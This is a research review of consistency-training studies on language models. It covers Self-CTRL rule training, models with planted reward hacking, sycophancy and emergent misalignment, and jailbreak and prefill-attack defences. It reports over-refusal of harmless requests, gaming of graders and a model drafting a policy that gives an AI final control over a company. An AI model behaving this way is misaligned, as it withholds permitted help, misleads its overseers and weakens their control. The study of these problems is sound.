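No formula can score how well a response follows a rule written in ordinary language, so Llama itself judges this under eight different instructions. Four instructions each favor a moral theory, such as utilitarianism or care ethics, and the other four each reject one. Llama must answer "no" if the rule is about a different topic from the request. The score under each instruction is Llama's probability of answering "yes", rescaled as in the first section, and φ is the average of the eight scores.

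The panel should disagree about a vague rule and agree about a precise one. But its members are all the same small model, so they can make the same mistake. Some of the instructions are also nearly the same. For example, the one that rejects deontology and the one that rejects virtue ethics both tell the judge to look at consequences.

The panel's question is also a weaker test than the coin formula. The formula tests whether the stated probability predicts the flips, while the judges only decide whether a response obeys a rule. A refusal rarely breaks a rule that lists forbidden content, so it can score well even when the rule gives no reason to refuse. Pres and colleagues first asked the judges how likely each response was under the rule, but the answers varied too little to train on. They call the switch to the weaker question their biggest limitation.

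### Results in each direction

| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Untrained | Rules trained | Both trained | Behavior trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused, of requests its stated rule forbids (%) | 36 | 92 | 91 | 62 |
| HarmBench failures (%) | 15.0 | somewhat lower | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Harmless requests refused (%) | 1 or 3 | 3 | 7 | 10 |

For the first row, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash read the model's stated rule and wrote some requests the rule forbids and others it allows. The model then responded to them. Training on the stated rules raised the share of forbidden requests the model refused from 36% to 92%, and the model still complied with 99% of the allowed ones.

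Part of this gain may come from easier requests, because a model can do well on this test by stating rules that forbid only what it would refuse anyway. After rule training, the model's rule on existential risk mentioned instructions for creating a deadly pandemic, and Gemini wrote a request for the steps to engineer a lethal virus, which most chatbots would refuse. After behavior training, the rule on privacy mentioned identification numbers, and Gemini wrote a request for a sample passport number for an invented Canadian. Pres and colleagues used a small part of this test to choose their training settings, and every run used the same random seed.

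A second test avoids the first problem, because Gemini wrote its 400 borderline requests without seeing any rule. It then predicted whether the model would refuse each one, with and without reading the stated rule. Pres and colleagues report the gain as a share of the largest gain possible:

$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{accuracy with the rule}-\text{accuracy without it}}{1-\text{accuracy without it}}$$

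The gain was −0.09 for the untrained model, 0.81 after rule training, 0.66 after training on both, and −0.29 after behavior training. For three of these models, the accuracy without the rule is known, so the formula gives the accuracy with the rule.

| Gemini's accuracy (%) | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 73.0 | about 71 |
| Rules trained | 73.2 | about 95 |
| Behavior trained | 78.5 | about 72 |

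Rule training therefore made the stated rules much more informative. However, the trained rules often forbid only extreme content, which these borderline requests avoid by design. If the model complied with 95% of the requests, Gemini could have reached the same accuracy by always predicting "comply". This may not explain much of the gain, since Llama refused a substantial share of the training requests, but the accuracy of always predicting "comply" would be a useful comparison.

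Behavior training produced the largest safety gain, reducing the failure rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, from 15.0% to 0.5%. The model also refused harmless requests more often, and its refusal rate on 300 ordinary chatbot requests rose to 10%.

When describing behavior training, the paper says the untrained model refused 1% of harmless requests, but it also calls the 3% refusal rate after rule training "unchanged". Perhaps 1% is correct and Pres and colleagues treated the two-point difference as no change. Either way, behavior training added 7 to 9 refusals per 100 harmless requests. They call this a small shift, but a user who was refused on every tenth ordinary request would probably notice.

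The model seems to have kept its general knowledge after all three kinds of training. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, stayed within about two points of the original 62%, though a sample of 200 questions could miss a moderate loss.

### Whether the stated rule made a difference

The model could have become safer on HarmBench without following its stated rule, because behavior training rewards responses that a judge approves of, and a judge may approve of a cautious response whatever the rule is. To test this, Pres and colleagues trained a baseline without showing the judge any stated rule. The judge received only the request and the response, and decided whether it would endorse giving that response itself.

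Training against the stated rule had raised refusals of forbidden requests from 36% to 62% on the test with Gemini's forbidden and allowed requests. This baseline did slightly better, so there is no sign on this test that showing the judge the rule helped. Pres and colleagues suggest that the model already has some usable knowledge of its own policy, and that a sampled rule can narrow the reward too much.

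The accuracy figures above support the same conclusion. Given the rule, Gemini predicted the untrained model correctly about 71% of the time and the behavior-trained model about 72% of the time. The rules therefore remained almost as poor a guide to the model's behavior on new requests as they were before training. Gemini's accuracy without the rule rose more, from 73.0% for the untrained model to 78.5% for the behavior-trained model and 81.5% for the baseline. Pres and colleagues explain that the untrained rules are vague, so training the model to satisfy them moves it towards generic good behavior, which an outsider can predict without reading the rules.

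There is some evidence on the other side, since the panel's average agreement score on validation requests was 0.77 after behavior training and 0.61 for the baseline. But only the behavior-trained model had trained on that score, so it would be expected to score higher. A more informative control would give the judge a rule from the wrong category during training. If training with a privacy rule made responses about hate speech as safe as training with a hate speech rule did, the content of the rule would not matter.

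The evidence for training the rules themselves is better. A baseline whose judge rated each rule without seeing a response scored only 0.42 on agreement, compared with 0.84 for Self-CTRL. Self-CTRL again trained on this score, but the large gain in Gemini's predictions supports the result.

Behavior training made the model more predictable but its explanations less useful. This is also evidence against the earlier position paper, in which Pres and colleagues expected the two directions to help each other because better-aligned models would be easier to explain. Training in both directions at once gave a compromise, with a HarmBench failure rate of 3.5% and a gain of 0.66 from reading the rules.

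### Vague rules, blanket refusals and rules about something else

In early runs, the model often stated the same rule for every category, such as "be safe". A judge can accept almost any response as safe, so the rule fits almost any behavior and doesn't help predict what the model will do. This is a form of trivial consistency, like answering "false" to every factual question.

Pres and colleagues made vague rules harder to use. They grouped Anthropic's overlapping principles into broader categories, so that different requests would call for different rules. In their prompt, they asked for concrete criteria, including what the model will and won't generate, and under what conditions. The panel also helps, since a vague rule is less likely to satisfy eight judges with different instructions than a single judge.

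Another trivial solution is for the model to state that it refuses everything and then do so. Its rule would be perfectly accurate and its answers useless. When behavior is in training, Pres and colleagues therefore add a second judge, which penalises refusals that the stated rule doesn't require:

$$r=r_{\text{panel}}+0.4\,r_{\text{engagement}}$$

An unnecessary refusal that satisfies the whole panel gets a reward of 1.0, and a helpful answer that satisfies the whole panel gets 1.4. But a helpful answer with an average panel score of 0.5 gets only 0.9, which is less than the refusal gets. This may be one reason refusals of harmless requests rose. Self-CTRL also mixes in ordinary instruction-following examples to keep the model in the habit of answering.

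One published example shows another kind of trivial consistency that these remedies did not prevent. A user asks the model to read university applications and point out candidates from minority backgrounds who might struggle with the university's "traditional values". The untrained model says it won't promote discrimination, then offers to do the analysis. After behavior training, it refuses. After rule training, it still asks for the applications, but its rule for hate speech now forbids suicide instructions, recipes for explosives and the addresses of public figures.

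All eight judges accepted this pair, although they were prompted to answer "no" when the rule was about a different topic. In another example, the model drafts a policy that gives an AI assistant final control over a company's priorities. The model's new rule for requests about human control over AI forbids instructions for hacking credit card systems, and all eight judges accepted that pair too. These rules are specific enough to pass the test for vagueness, but the model can't break them while answering these requests. The implication score in the second section had the same weakness, because a model that affirmed no antecedents could not violate a rule.

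The narrower rules are still an improvement by the standard of Pres and colleagues, who count an explanation as good if it helps someone predict what the model will do, even if the policy it describes is bad. The original rule on discrimination led readers to expect a refusal, but the model didn't refuse. The new rule doesn't create that expectation, provided the reader notices that it omits discrimination.

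### Too few refusals to learn from

The method worked less well on Qwen3-8B, which complied with most of the training requests. The panel was nearly unanimous from the first step and agreement started high, so there was little disagreement for training to reduce. Agreement levelled off at around 0.8.

Suppose a model complies with 98 of 100 requests. The rules "I refuse to help build weapons" and "I refuse anything harmful" may fit those 98 responses equally well if the judges consider the responses harmless. Only requests that the model refuses, or that are close to ones it would refuse, can show which rule describes the model better.

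Qwen's results fit this explanation. Both before and after training, it complied with nearly all of Gemini's requests that its rules allowed, but was less reliable at refusing those they forbade. Reading its rules made its behavior only slightly easier to predict. Training the behavior, alone or with the rules, made Qwen safer on HarmBench but also made it refuse more harmless requests.

Pres and colleagues recommend adding requests on both sides of the boundary, especially ambiguous ones, but have not yet tested this. Before training, a developer could at least detect the problem by counting how many of the requests the model refuses.

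## When agreement preserves a fault

Self-CTRL rewards a model when its stated rules match its behavior, and a model can earn that reward even if both are bad. Africa and Mani, of the UK AI Security Institute, tested how much this weakness matters in consistency training more generally. They trained models to misbehave, then trained them to agree with themselves, and measured the misbehavior again. Some kinds of misbehavior usually decreased, but sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) usually increased.

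### 108 models with planted faults

Africa and Mani made 108 copies of seven open-weight models, which have 7 to 70 billion parameters, and planted one of four faults in each copy. For each fault, they used five copies of each of the five smaller models and one copy of each of the two 70-billion-parameter models.

| Fault | Training that planted it | Test | Average rate before consistency training |
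|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | About 1,000 examples of gaming a scoring rule | 24 tasks that a model can game, for example by choosing a lenient grader | 76.1% |
| Broad misbehavior | Risky financial advice | 56 open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world | 18.0% |
| Spurious cue | Restaurant reviews in which mentions of "ambiance" went with high ratings | 4,279 reviews that break this pattern | 40.3% |
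| Sycophancy | About 20 arithmetic problems in which the model confirms a user's correct answer | Problems in which the user's answer is wrong | 77.6% |

Broad misbehavior, usually called *emergent misalignment*, is harmful behavior that spreads beyond the narrow subject of the training.

### Seven ways to make a model agree with itself

In five of the methods, the faulty model writes answers to new prompts, and then trains on some version of them. Three of these five select among the answers:

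- *Self-confidence* draws three random answers and keeps the one with the highest average log-probability per token.
- *Diverse decoding* produces three answers with different search procedures, and a separate ranking model picks one.
- *Multi-view* asks for a plain answer, a step-by-step answer and an answer in a structured data format. It keeps the plain answer if a judge model finds that it agrees with at least one of the others, and otherwise drops the prompt.

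In the other two, the model works on its own answer. In *self-refinement*, the model writes a draft and then improves it. In *self-rewarding*, the model scores its answer from 0 to 5 and puts the score before the answer. The name is a little misleading, because low-scoring answers stay in the training data with their scores.

The last two methods use pairs of prompts. For the daffodil, the clean prompt might be "Is a daffodil a flower?" and the cued prompt "I don't think so, but is a daffodil a flower?" *Bias-augmented consistency training* (BCT) records the model's answer to the clean prompt and fine-tunes the model to give the same answer to the cued one. *Activation consistency training* (ACT), which Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, matches the model's internal activations instead of its answers. It minimises

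$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\ell,t}\left\|h_{\ell,t}(\text{cued})-h^{0}_{\ell,t}(\text{clean})\right\|^2$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$, $h^0$ is its value before training, and $N$ is the number of layers and positions compared.

Both methods hold the clean side fixed. Suppose a model answers "yes" to the clean prompt 90% of the time and to the cued prompt 50% of the time. Training pulls the cued rate towards 90%. A loss that measured only the gap between the two rates could also reach zero by pulling the clean rate down to 50%. The methods therefore require someone to choose in advance which prompt to trust, even though they aren't given the right answer.

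### What happened to each fault

The table shows the share of runs in which the fault became rarer, with the average change in percentage points in brackets. It covers the five smaller models. The last row is a control, run on four of them, in which the model trains on a single answer of its own with no selection or revision. The model generates that answer by choosing the most likely token at each step.

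| Method | Reward hacking | Broad misbehavior | Spurious cue | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | 44% (−2.8) | 45% (0.0) | 28% (+2.2) | 12% (+4.2) |
| Diverse decoding | 80% (−27.7) | 38% (+0.2) | 61% (−3.9) | 42% (−1.7) |
| Multi-view | 44% (−2.0) | 74% (−1.4) | 36% (+2.5) | 20% (+4.2) |
| Self-refinement | 80% (−11.6) | 76% (−5.3) | 48% (+0.1) | 24% (+7.8) |
| Self-rewarding | 40% (−1.5) | 68% (−1.9) | 60% (−2.7) | 24% (+6.0) |
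| BCT | 95% (−48.5) | 95% (−17.5) | 70% (−13.2) | 35% (+10.0) |
| ACT | 100% (−55.2) | 95% (−17.2) | 30% (+9.5) | 10% (+18.8) |
| Control | 70% (−7.1) | 80% (−0.8) | 40% (+1.2) | 30% (−0.7) |

With the 70-billion-parameter models included, the seven methods reduced reward hacking in 63% of runs, broad misbehavior in 72%, reliance on the spurious cue in 50% and sycophancy in 25%. Results varied widely between runs. Diverse decoding cut reward hacking by 27.7 points on average, but the standard deviation was 28.6.

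The share of runs somewhat exaggerates the harm, because a run with no change counts the same as a rise. If a model agreed with every wrong answer before training and still does afterward, the run counts against the method even though the model couldn't have gotten worse. Some of the sycophantic models probably started near 100%, since their rates averaged 77.6% with a standard deviation of 28.5 points. In the control, sycophancy fell in only 30% of runs, yet it fell slightly on average. The averages are a better guide, and they also show sycophancy rising for six of the seven methods.

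BCT and ACT seem to reduce reward hacking the most, but they may have damaged the models too badly for them to misbehave. Models trained with these methods averaged 0.26 and 0.28 on MMLU, where random guessing scores 0.25, while models trained with the other five methods averaged about 0.52. These figures are uncertain, because the runs that average about 0.52 in one table average 0.37 in another. A model that can't answer an exam question probably can't exploit a test either, so part of the improvement may be trivial consistency.

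The results also changed with scale. In the 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking rose in all ten runs, by 23 points on average, while broad misbehavior fell in all ten, by 22 points. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models exploit tests more coherently, which would make the fault more stable. With only two models and one copy of each per fault, the evidence about large models is limited, but it is a reason for caution when extrapolating from small ones.

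Reducing the planted fault did not make models safer in general. On StrongREJECT, a set of forbidden requests, the average score for harmful compliance rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after consistency training, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. An appendix describes this rise as a recovery of safety, but the main text and the figure's caption treat higher scores as worse.

### How selection can spread a fault

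Africa and Mani also prove when selecting answers by score can make a fault more or less common. Suppose we draw $k$ answers independently from the model and keep the one with the highest score. Let $\eta(s)$ be the probability that an answer with score $s$ is faulty. If $\eta$ never falls as the score rises, the kept answer is at least as likely to be faulty as a random one, and this probability never falls as $k$ grows. If $\eta$ never rises with the score, the probability that the kept answer is faulty never rises as $k$ grows.

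Suppose 30% of a model's answers are faulty and faulty answers always score higher than sound ones. If the method samples three answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, it keeps a faulty answer unless all three are sound. That has probability 0.7³ ≈ 0.34, so the kept answer is faulty 66% of the time. With 16 samples, it is faulty 99.7% of the time. If faulty answers always score lower, the method keeps one of three only when all three are faulty, which happens 0.3³ ≈ 3% of the time. If the score is unrelated to the fault, the kept answer is faulty 30% of the time, however many samples the method draws.

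In the experiments, scores were only weakly related to faults. For one 70-billion-parameter model, between 47% and 56% of answers showed reward hacking in each tenth of the score range. If that relation is linear, keeping the highest-scoring of three answers changes the rate by about 2 percentage points. Most of the other curves also varied by less than 10 points. Keeping the best of three therefore can't directly explain a change of 20 or 30 points. However, the proposition covers only the answers that a method keeps, and a model may generalise from them in unexpected ways.

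### Training on the model's own text

If selection caused the changes, drawing more samples should strengthen them. Africa and Mani tested three methods on reward hacking in Llama-3.1-8B, using from 1 to 16 samples. With one sample, and so no selection, reward hacking fell by 15 to 22 points. With 16 samples it fell by only 7 to 10, and with two or four samples diverse decoding made it worse. It's unclear whether these are percentage points, because the paper gives a starting rate of 22.8% but reports a fall of 39.0 points from the same rate in a related test. The comparison between one sample and many doesn't depend on the units.

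The control in the table gives similar evidence. Training on a single unselected answer reduced reward hacking in 70% of runs and broad misbehavior in 80%, at least as often as most of the consistency methods did. Diverse decoding and BCT still reduced reward hacking by significantly more than the control did.

Africa and Mani conclude that the main cause is a shift in the text the model trains on. This is plausible but not very specific. Training a model on ordinary random samples of its own text would not, on average, change it in any particular direction, because the samples already follow the model's own probabilities. The change must come from a difference between the training text and ordinary samples, such as a preference for likely tokens, the 256-token limit or an instruction to improve a draft. The experiments don't show which of these matters.

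A test that mixed in other models' answers makes the explanation harder to accept as it stands. Replacing half of the training answers with ones from a plain 8-billion-parameter Llama increased the reduction in reward hacking from 19.5 to 39.0 points. The plain model had never learned the fault, so its answers work somewhat like an external standard. But answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama, which also lacked the fault, shrank the reduction from 24.9 points to 2.4. The starting figures of 19.5 and 24.9 are for the same condition, so the gap between them gives some idea of the noise.

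For sycophancy, selection and revision may matter more. The control left it almost unchanged on average, while self-refinement raised it by 7.8 points and multi-view by 4.2. In paired comparisons with the control, however, only multi-view was significantly worse (p = 0.042), and with several methods compared, one such result could be due to chance. An independent reward model (a model trained to score answers) doesn't remove a fault unless its scores penalize that fault. When Africa and Mani used one to select the training answers, sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs, though the average rise was just 1.5 points.

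They explain the difference between faults by describing sycophancy as a stable habit and reward hacking as a brittle one. Sycophantic answers tend to follow one template of validation and praise, while models game tests in many ways. Answers from two Llama models of different sizes differed about ten times as much on reward-hacking prompts as on sycophancy prompts. This supports the explanation, but it compares two models, while the explanation is about how one model's answers vary.

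### Sycophancy fell in ordinary models

Irpan and colleagues had reported the opposite result for sycophancy. They applied BCT and ACT to four Gemma models and to Gemini 2.5 Flash, without first planting a fault. In each cued prompt, the user stated a preference for a wrong answer and then asked a multiple-choice question. The table shows how often the models avoided the user's wrong answer on MMLU questions not used in training.

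| Avoided the suggested answer (%) | Before | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 |

All the Gemma models improved by roughly 10 to 15 points. On Gemini, BCT cut the failure rate from 14.0% to 10.8%, while the gain from ACT was too small to distinguish from noise. ACT lowered Gemini's accuracy on the unmodified questions from 90.3% to 87.8%.

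The model's own answers were better training targets here than answers prepared in advance. Irpan and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemini on a fixed set of answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo, a much older model. Gemini's accuracy fell to 66.4%, and it avoided the suggested answer 81.4% of the time, less often than before. Training on a fixed external standard therefore helps only if that standard is better than what the model already does.

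Matching answers across prompts had a much larger effect on jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request. For this training, Irpan and colleagues kept only examples in which the model refused the plain request and answered the disguised one. Every training target was therefore a refusal of a harmful request, which is the correct response. BCT cut the success rate of one set of jailbreaks on Gemini from 67.8% to 2.9%. But on a test of harmless requests that look harmful, the share that the model answered also fell, from 98.1% to 73.1%. Irpan and colleagues warn that the same training could make a model consistently unsafe if it doesn't behave well on clean prompts.

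### Matching attention and other internal layers

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, by Gautam, Shah and colleagues, including Africa (2026), extends the idea to two other parts of the network. One method matches attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token. The other matches activations inside the MLP blocks, which process each token separately.

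On five chat-trained models, the attention method cut the rate of biased answers to about 2% of its original level, and the MLP method cut it to 19%. But every version of the attention method that Gautam and colleagues tuned on Gemma-3-4B scored between 71% and 89% on a separate sycophancy benchmark from Anthropic, which they say resists all current methods. Training a model to ignore a hint in a multiple-choice question evidently doesn't remove every kind of sycophancy.

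They also found that a model can fully satisfy the consistency objective and keep the fault. In a *prefill attack*, an attacker writes the first words of the model's reply, such as "Yes, absolutely", and the model continues from them. A language model processes each token using only the tokens before it, so the model's activations on the prompt are identical with and without the attacker's words. Any method that compares those activations therefore has a loss of zero while the attack still works. BCT compares the model's next-token predictions after the attacker's words begin, and it eliminated the attack's effect on their test.

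The next table shows how training Gemma-3-27B against one problem affected others. "Frustration" is a judge's score, from 0 to 10, of how much the model's replies resemble distress after a user has rejected many answers in a row.

| Training | Biased answers, relative to untrained | Jailbreak success | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.49 | 4.50 |
| MLP matching on sycophancy | 0.04 | 0.47 | 5.91 |
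| BCT on jailbreaks | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| BCT on frustration | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.54 |

BCT on frustration taught the model to stay calm and keep helping. That was the right response to a discouraging user, but the training also raised the jailbreak success rate from 49% to 87%. BCT on jailbreaks more than halved the biased answers but did not lower the jailbreak success rate in this model.

### What could explain the disagreement

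Africa and Mani attribute their different result to their starting models, which were already sycophantic. The answers those models generated for their own training were therefore often sycophantic too, whereas ordinary models usually answer clean prompts well. The work on aligned models fits this explanation. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) also starts from aligned models and reports a gain in safety.

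The explanation works less well for BCT and ACT, the two methods that both studies used. In Africa and Mani's example, the clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21. In the cued prompt, a user suggests 14 and asks whether that is right. Because the clean prompt contains no suggestion to agree with, even a very sycophantic model should answer it with 7. If the model learned to give the same answer to the cued prompt, it would correct the user.

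How the studies pair their prompts may be part of the reason. Irpan and colleagues put the user's opinion before an otherwise identical question, so both prompts end with the same words, and they apply ACT only to those words. They found that matching at all positions made training unstable. The two arithmetic prompts are worded differently throughout and share almost no ending, so matching them position by position would either compare very few words or force unrelated words to have similar activations. This might explain the exam scores near chance. It is also unclear how BCT was implemented. The main text describes training on the model's clean answer, as in the earlier work, but the appendix describes matching predictions over the part where the two prompts overlap.

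For the five methods that train on the model's own answers, most of the average rise in sycophancy seems to come from one model. Africa and Mani report that sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in Llama-3.1-8B and fell by 0.2 in its instruction-trained version. The average rise over all five small models was about 4 points, so if the models are weighted equally, the other three rose by about 0.3 on average. Africa and Mani conclude that instruction training protects a model, which would help to reconcile the studies, since Gautam and colleagues used only instruction-trained models. But two of the other three, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, also appear from their names to be base models, and they apparently didn't share the large rise.

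The tests differ too. One study tests whether a model confirms a wrong calculation after training it on about 20 examples to confirm correct ones. The other two mostly count how often a model picks a suggested option in a multiple-choice exam. None of the three studies reports applying the procedure of Irpan and colleagues, with matching question endings, to the models with planted sycophancy. That experiment would show whether the starting model or the method explains the difference. Africa and Mani advise developers to remove sycophancy before consistency training and to test for it again afterwards.

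## When the rules are wrong, incomplete or in conflict

A model trained to agree with itself can keep the faults it started with. Training it to agree with an outside set of rules avoids that problem, but the model may then learn any faults in the rules.

### A penguin that flies

An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose the fact base lists "a penguin is a bird" as true and the rule set includes "if X is a bird, X can fly". The model already accepts that a penguin is a bird, but correctly gives "a penguin can fly" a probability of 0.05. With the antecedent fixed as true, the semantic loss is −ln 0.05 = 3.00. Raising the probability to 0.95 cuts the loss to 0.05.

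This would score as a success on most of the usual measures. Training raises the model's scores for agreement with the fact base and for self-consistency from 0 of 1 to 1 of 1, because the model no longer affirms the antecedent while denying the consequent. Only factual accuracy can reveal the mistake, and only if the fact base lists "a penguin can fly" as false. A fact base whose labels come from applying its own rules, as many of BeliefBank's do, will list the statement as true.

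Now suppose someone adds the rule "a penguin cannot fly". If training penalises violations of the two rules separately, the total loss is −ln p − ln(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives to "a penguin can fly". The loss is 3.05 at the model's original p of 0.05 and falls to its minimum of 1.39 when p is 0.5. Training therefore pushes the model away from the correct answer and towards treating both answers as equally likely.

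Compiling both rules and the fact into one formula fails differently. No labelling satisfies all three, so the probability of obeying the formula is 0 whatever the model answers. The loss is infinite, and training has no gradient to follow. If the developer leaves the fact out of the formula, the only labelling that satisfies both rules is one in which a penguin can't fly and isn't a bird, so training would remove the conflict by teaching the model that penguins aren't birds.

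A missing rule gives no training signal. If no rule links birds to feathers, "a penguin has feathers" doesn't appear in the loss. The model's answers about feathers can still drift, because the same parameters produce all its answers. The LoCo-LM trained only on implications drifted this way in its answers to negated sentences.

### Strict, permissive and incomparable formulas

Calanzone and colleagues didn't test their own warning about incorrect rules. Two of them, Teso and Vergari, later took part in an experiment that gives some idea of the damage such rules can do. Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, had language models translate written constraints into logical formulas, then used the formulas to train classifiers. They sort the faulty formulas into three types:

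- A *strict* formula allows only valid labellings but excludes some of them.
- A *permissive* formula allows every valid labelling and some invalid ones.
- An *incomparable* formula makes both kinds of error.

The penguin example can produce all three problems. In a simplified world, penguins are the only birds that can't fly. A classifier is given a picture of an animal and labels three statements true or false: it is a bird, it is a penguin, it can fly. Four of the eight possible labellings are valid, because the animal may be a penguin that can't fly, another bird that can, or a non-bird that either can or can't.

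| Rules | Labellings allowed | Wrongly allowed | Wrongly excluded | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penguins are birds and can't fly; other birds fly | 4 | 0 | 0 | correct |
| Penguins are birds; other birds fly | 5 | 1 | 0 | permissive |
| Penguins are birds and can't fly; all birds fly | 3 | 0 | 1 | strict |
| Penguins are birds; all birds fly | 4 | 1 | 1 | incomparable |

The strict rule set contains the earlier conflict: its rules can all be true at once only if there are no penguins. The incomparable rule set allows the same number of labellings as the correct one, so counting labellings wouldn't reveal the mistake.

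### Ruling an answer out, or only discouraging it

Bortolotti and colleagues use each formula in two ways. The first is a hard constraint, built into the classifier as its last layer:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{q(y\mid x)\,c(y)}{Z}$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ is a labelling and $q$ is the network's probability. The factor $c(y)$ is 1 if the labelling satisfies the formula and 0 if it doesn't, and $Z$ rescales the results to add up to 1.

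Suppose the network is given a picture of a penguin and assigns probability 0.90 to "flightless penguin", 0.06 to "some other bird, flying" and 0.04 to "not a bird, can't fly". The strict formula sets the first of these to 0, and the other two rise to 0.60 and 0.40. The classifier then labels the penguin a flying bird, and more pictures of penguins can't change that, because the formula always multiplies the right answer's probability by 0.

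The other method adds the semantic loss to the ordinary classification loss. For a picture labelled as a penguin, the classification loss rewards the right answer and the semantic loss penalizes it, so training balances the two. The classifier doesn't use the formula after training, so it can still give the right answer.

The same freedom lets the model break a correct rule. Dickens, Pryor and colleagues (2024), in *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems*, point out that training on constraints doesn't guarantee consistent predictions, because the system does no symbolic reasoning when it predicts.

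### What each kind of error did to the classifiers

The benchmark has 18 tasks, including handwritten arithmetic, sudoku, road scenes and paths across a game map. Each task comes with a correct formula for comparison. Three open-weight language models, gpt-oss-120b, Olmo-3-32B and Qwen3-8B, wrote the formulas used for training. The systems trained on those formulas are classifiers that don't generate text, so the results apply to language models only by analogy.

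With detailed written descriptions, 37 of the 41 usable formulas were exactly right, compared with 22 of 40 with shorter descriptions. The table below averages the per-task results for the shorter descriptions, where there are more errors to study, and leaves out formulas of unknown type. "Consistency" is the share of predictions that satisfy the correct formula. The hard-layer figures are changes relative to the same classifier with the correct formula, and the penalty figures are changes relative to a classifier trained without any logic.

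| Type of formula | Number | Hard layer, F1 | Hard layer, consistency | Penalty, F1 | Penalty, consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly correct | 22 | −0.06 | 0.00 | +0.03 | +0.16 |
| Permissive | 4 | −0.04 | 0.00 | +0.01 | +0.03 |
| Strict | 3 | −0.30 | 0.00 | −0.13 | −0.26 |
| Incomparable | 9 | −0.28 | −0.20 | −0.10 | −0.25 |

The loss of 0.06 for correct formulas is odd, since a formula that allows exactly the right labellings shouldn't lower F1. Nearly all of the loss comes from sudoku, where F1 fell by 0.23 to 0.49. Without sudoku, the average change is −0.01. A possible explanation is that the network sets the parameters of a circuit compiled from the formula, and the circuit's shape may depend on how the language model wrote the formula. Whatever the cause, a small drop in F1 isn't evidence of a wrong rule.

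Overly permissive formulas seem to have done almost no harm. On one image task, two formulas allowed about 19 times as many labellings as they should have, and F1 with the hard layer fell by 0.06 and 0.07. F1 fell by the same amount on that task with exactly correct formulas from the detailed descriptions, so the extra labellings apparently made no difference. Bortolotti and colleagues suggest that the classifiers learned from their training labels to give the invalid combinations low probability.

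That explanation limits how far the result generalizes. In the main Macaw test, the LoCo-LM had no labels for the consequents and had to get them from the rules. If a rule had been missing, nothing in the training data would have made up for it.

Strict formulas did much more harm. The clearest case was a task about patterns of colored shapes, for which all three language models at some point wrote a formula that allowed only 2% of the valid labellings.

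| Formula | Hard layer, F1 | Hard layer, consistency | Penalty, F1 | Penalty, consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Correct | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 2% formula, Qwen | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| 2% formula, Olmo | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| 2% formula, gpt-oss | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.35 |

With the hard layer, consistency stayed perfect while F1 fell by as much as 0.36. A strict formula allows only valid labellings, so every prediction satisfies the correct rules even when it is wrong for the picture. A developer who checked only consistency would miss the problem. The penalty reduced F1 less and made the problem visible, because consistency fell well below its level without any logic. The two losses conflicted, and the classifier ended up following neither the labels nor the formula.

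F1 gives partial credit, which probably kept it from falling further, since a permitted labelling may match the correct one on most labels. The percentage of labellings that a formula excludes doesn't reliably predict how much it lowers F1. Another strict formula excluded only 6% of the valid labellings but lowered F1 with the hard layer from 0.54 to 0.26, presumably because the excluded labellings were common in the data.

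One formula allowed only one labelling, so the hard layer had nothing to learn. With the penalty, the classifier reached a consistency of 0.86, but its F1 was 0.16, compared with 0.57 without any logic. This is another case of trivial consistency, caused here by a bad rule.

Incomparable formulas can force a classifier to break the correct rules. With Qwen's formula for road scenes, the hard-layer classifier violated the correct formula in every prediction, and its F1 fell from 0.31 to 0.03. Used as a penalty instead, the same formula lowered consistency from 0.65 to 0.38 and barely changed F1. The penalty is therefore safer when the rules may be wrong, but it enforces correct rules less reliably. Even with the correct sudoku formula, only 23% of predictions from the penalty-trained classifier obeyed the rules.

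Five of the generated formulas also contained conflicting rules and had no solution, like the penguin rules combined with the fact, so Bortolotti and colleagues couldn't train on them. A solver can easily find this kind of error before training starts, but it can't detect that "all birds fly" is false.

### Language models trained on falsehoods

None of the language-model experiments described so far trains a model on deliberately false logical rules. But Calanzone and colleagues warn in their ethics statement that someone could use invalid rules to steer a model towards chosen conclusions. They add that any method of training a model towards outside goals carries this risk, including reinforcement learning from human feedback.

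The closest evidence concerns false facts. Training a model on a false fact can also change its answers about what follows from that fact, as happened with the invented news in deductive closure training. *Believe It or Not* (2025) fine-tunes models on generated documents that present a false fact as true. The training instilled the fact more strongly when the documents fitted one shared description of the imaginary world and stated its content directly. Realistic writing mattered much less, and the apparent credibility of the people and institutions making the claims was also secondary. If rules work the same way, a consistent set of false rules could be more harmful than one with obvious conflicts.

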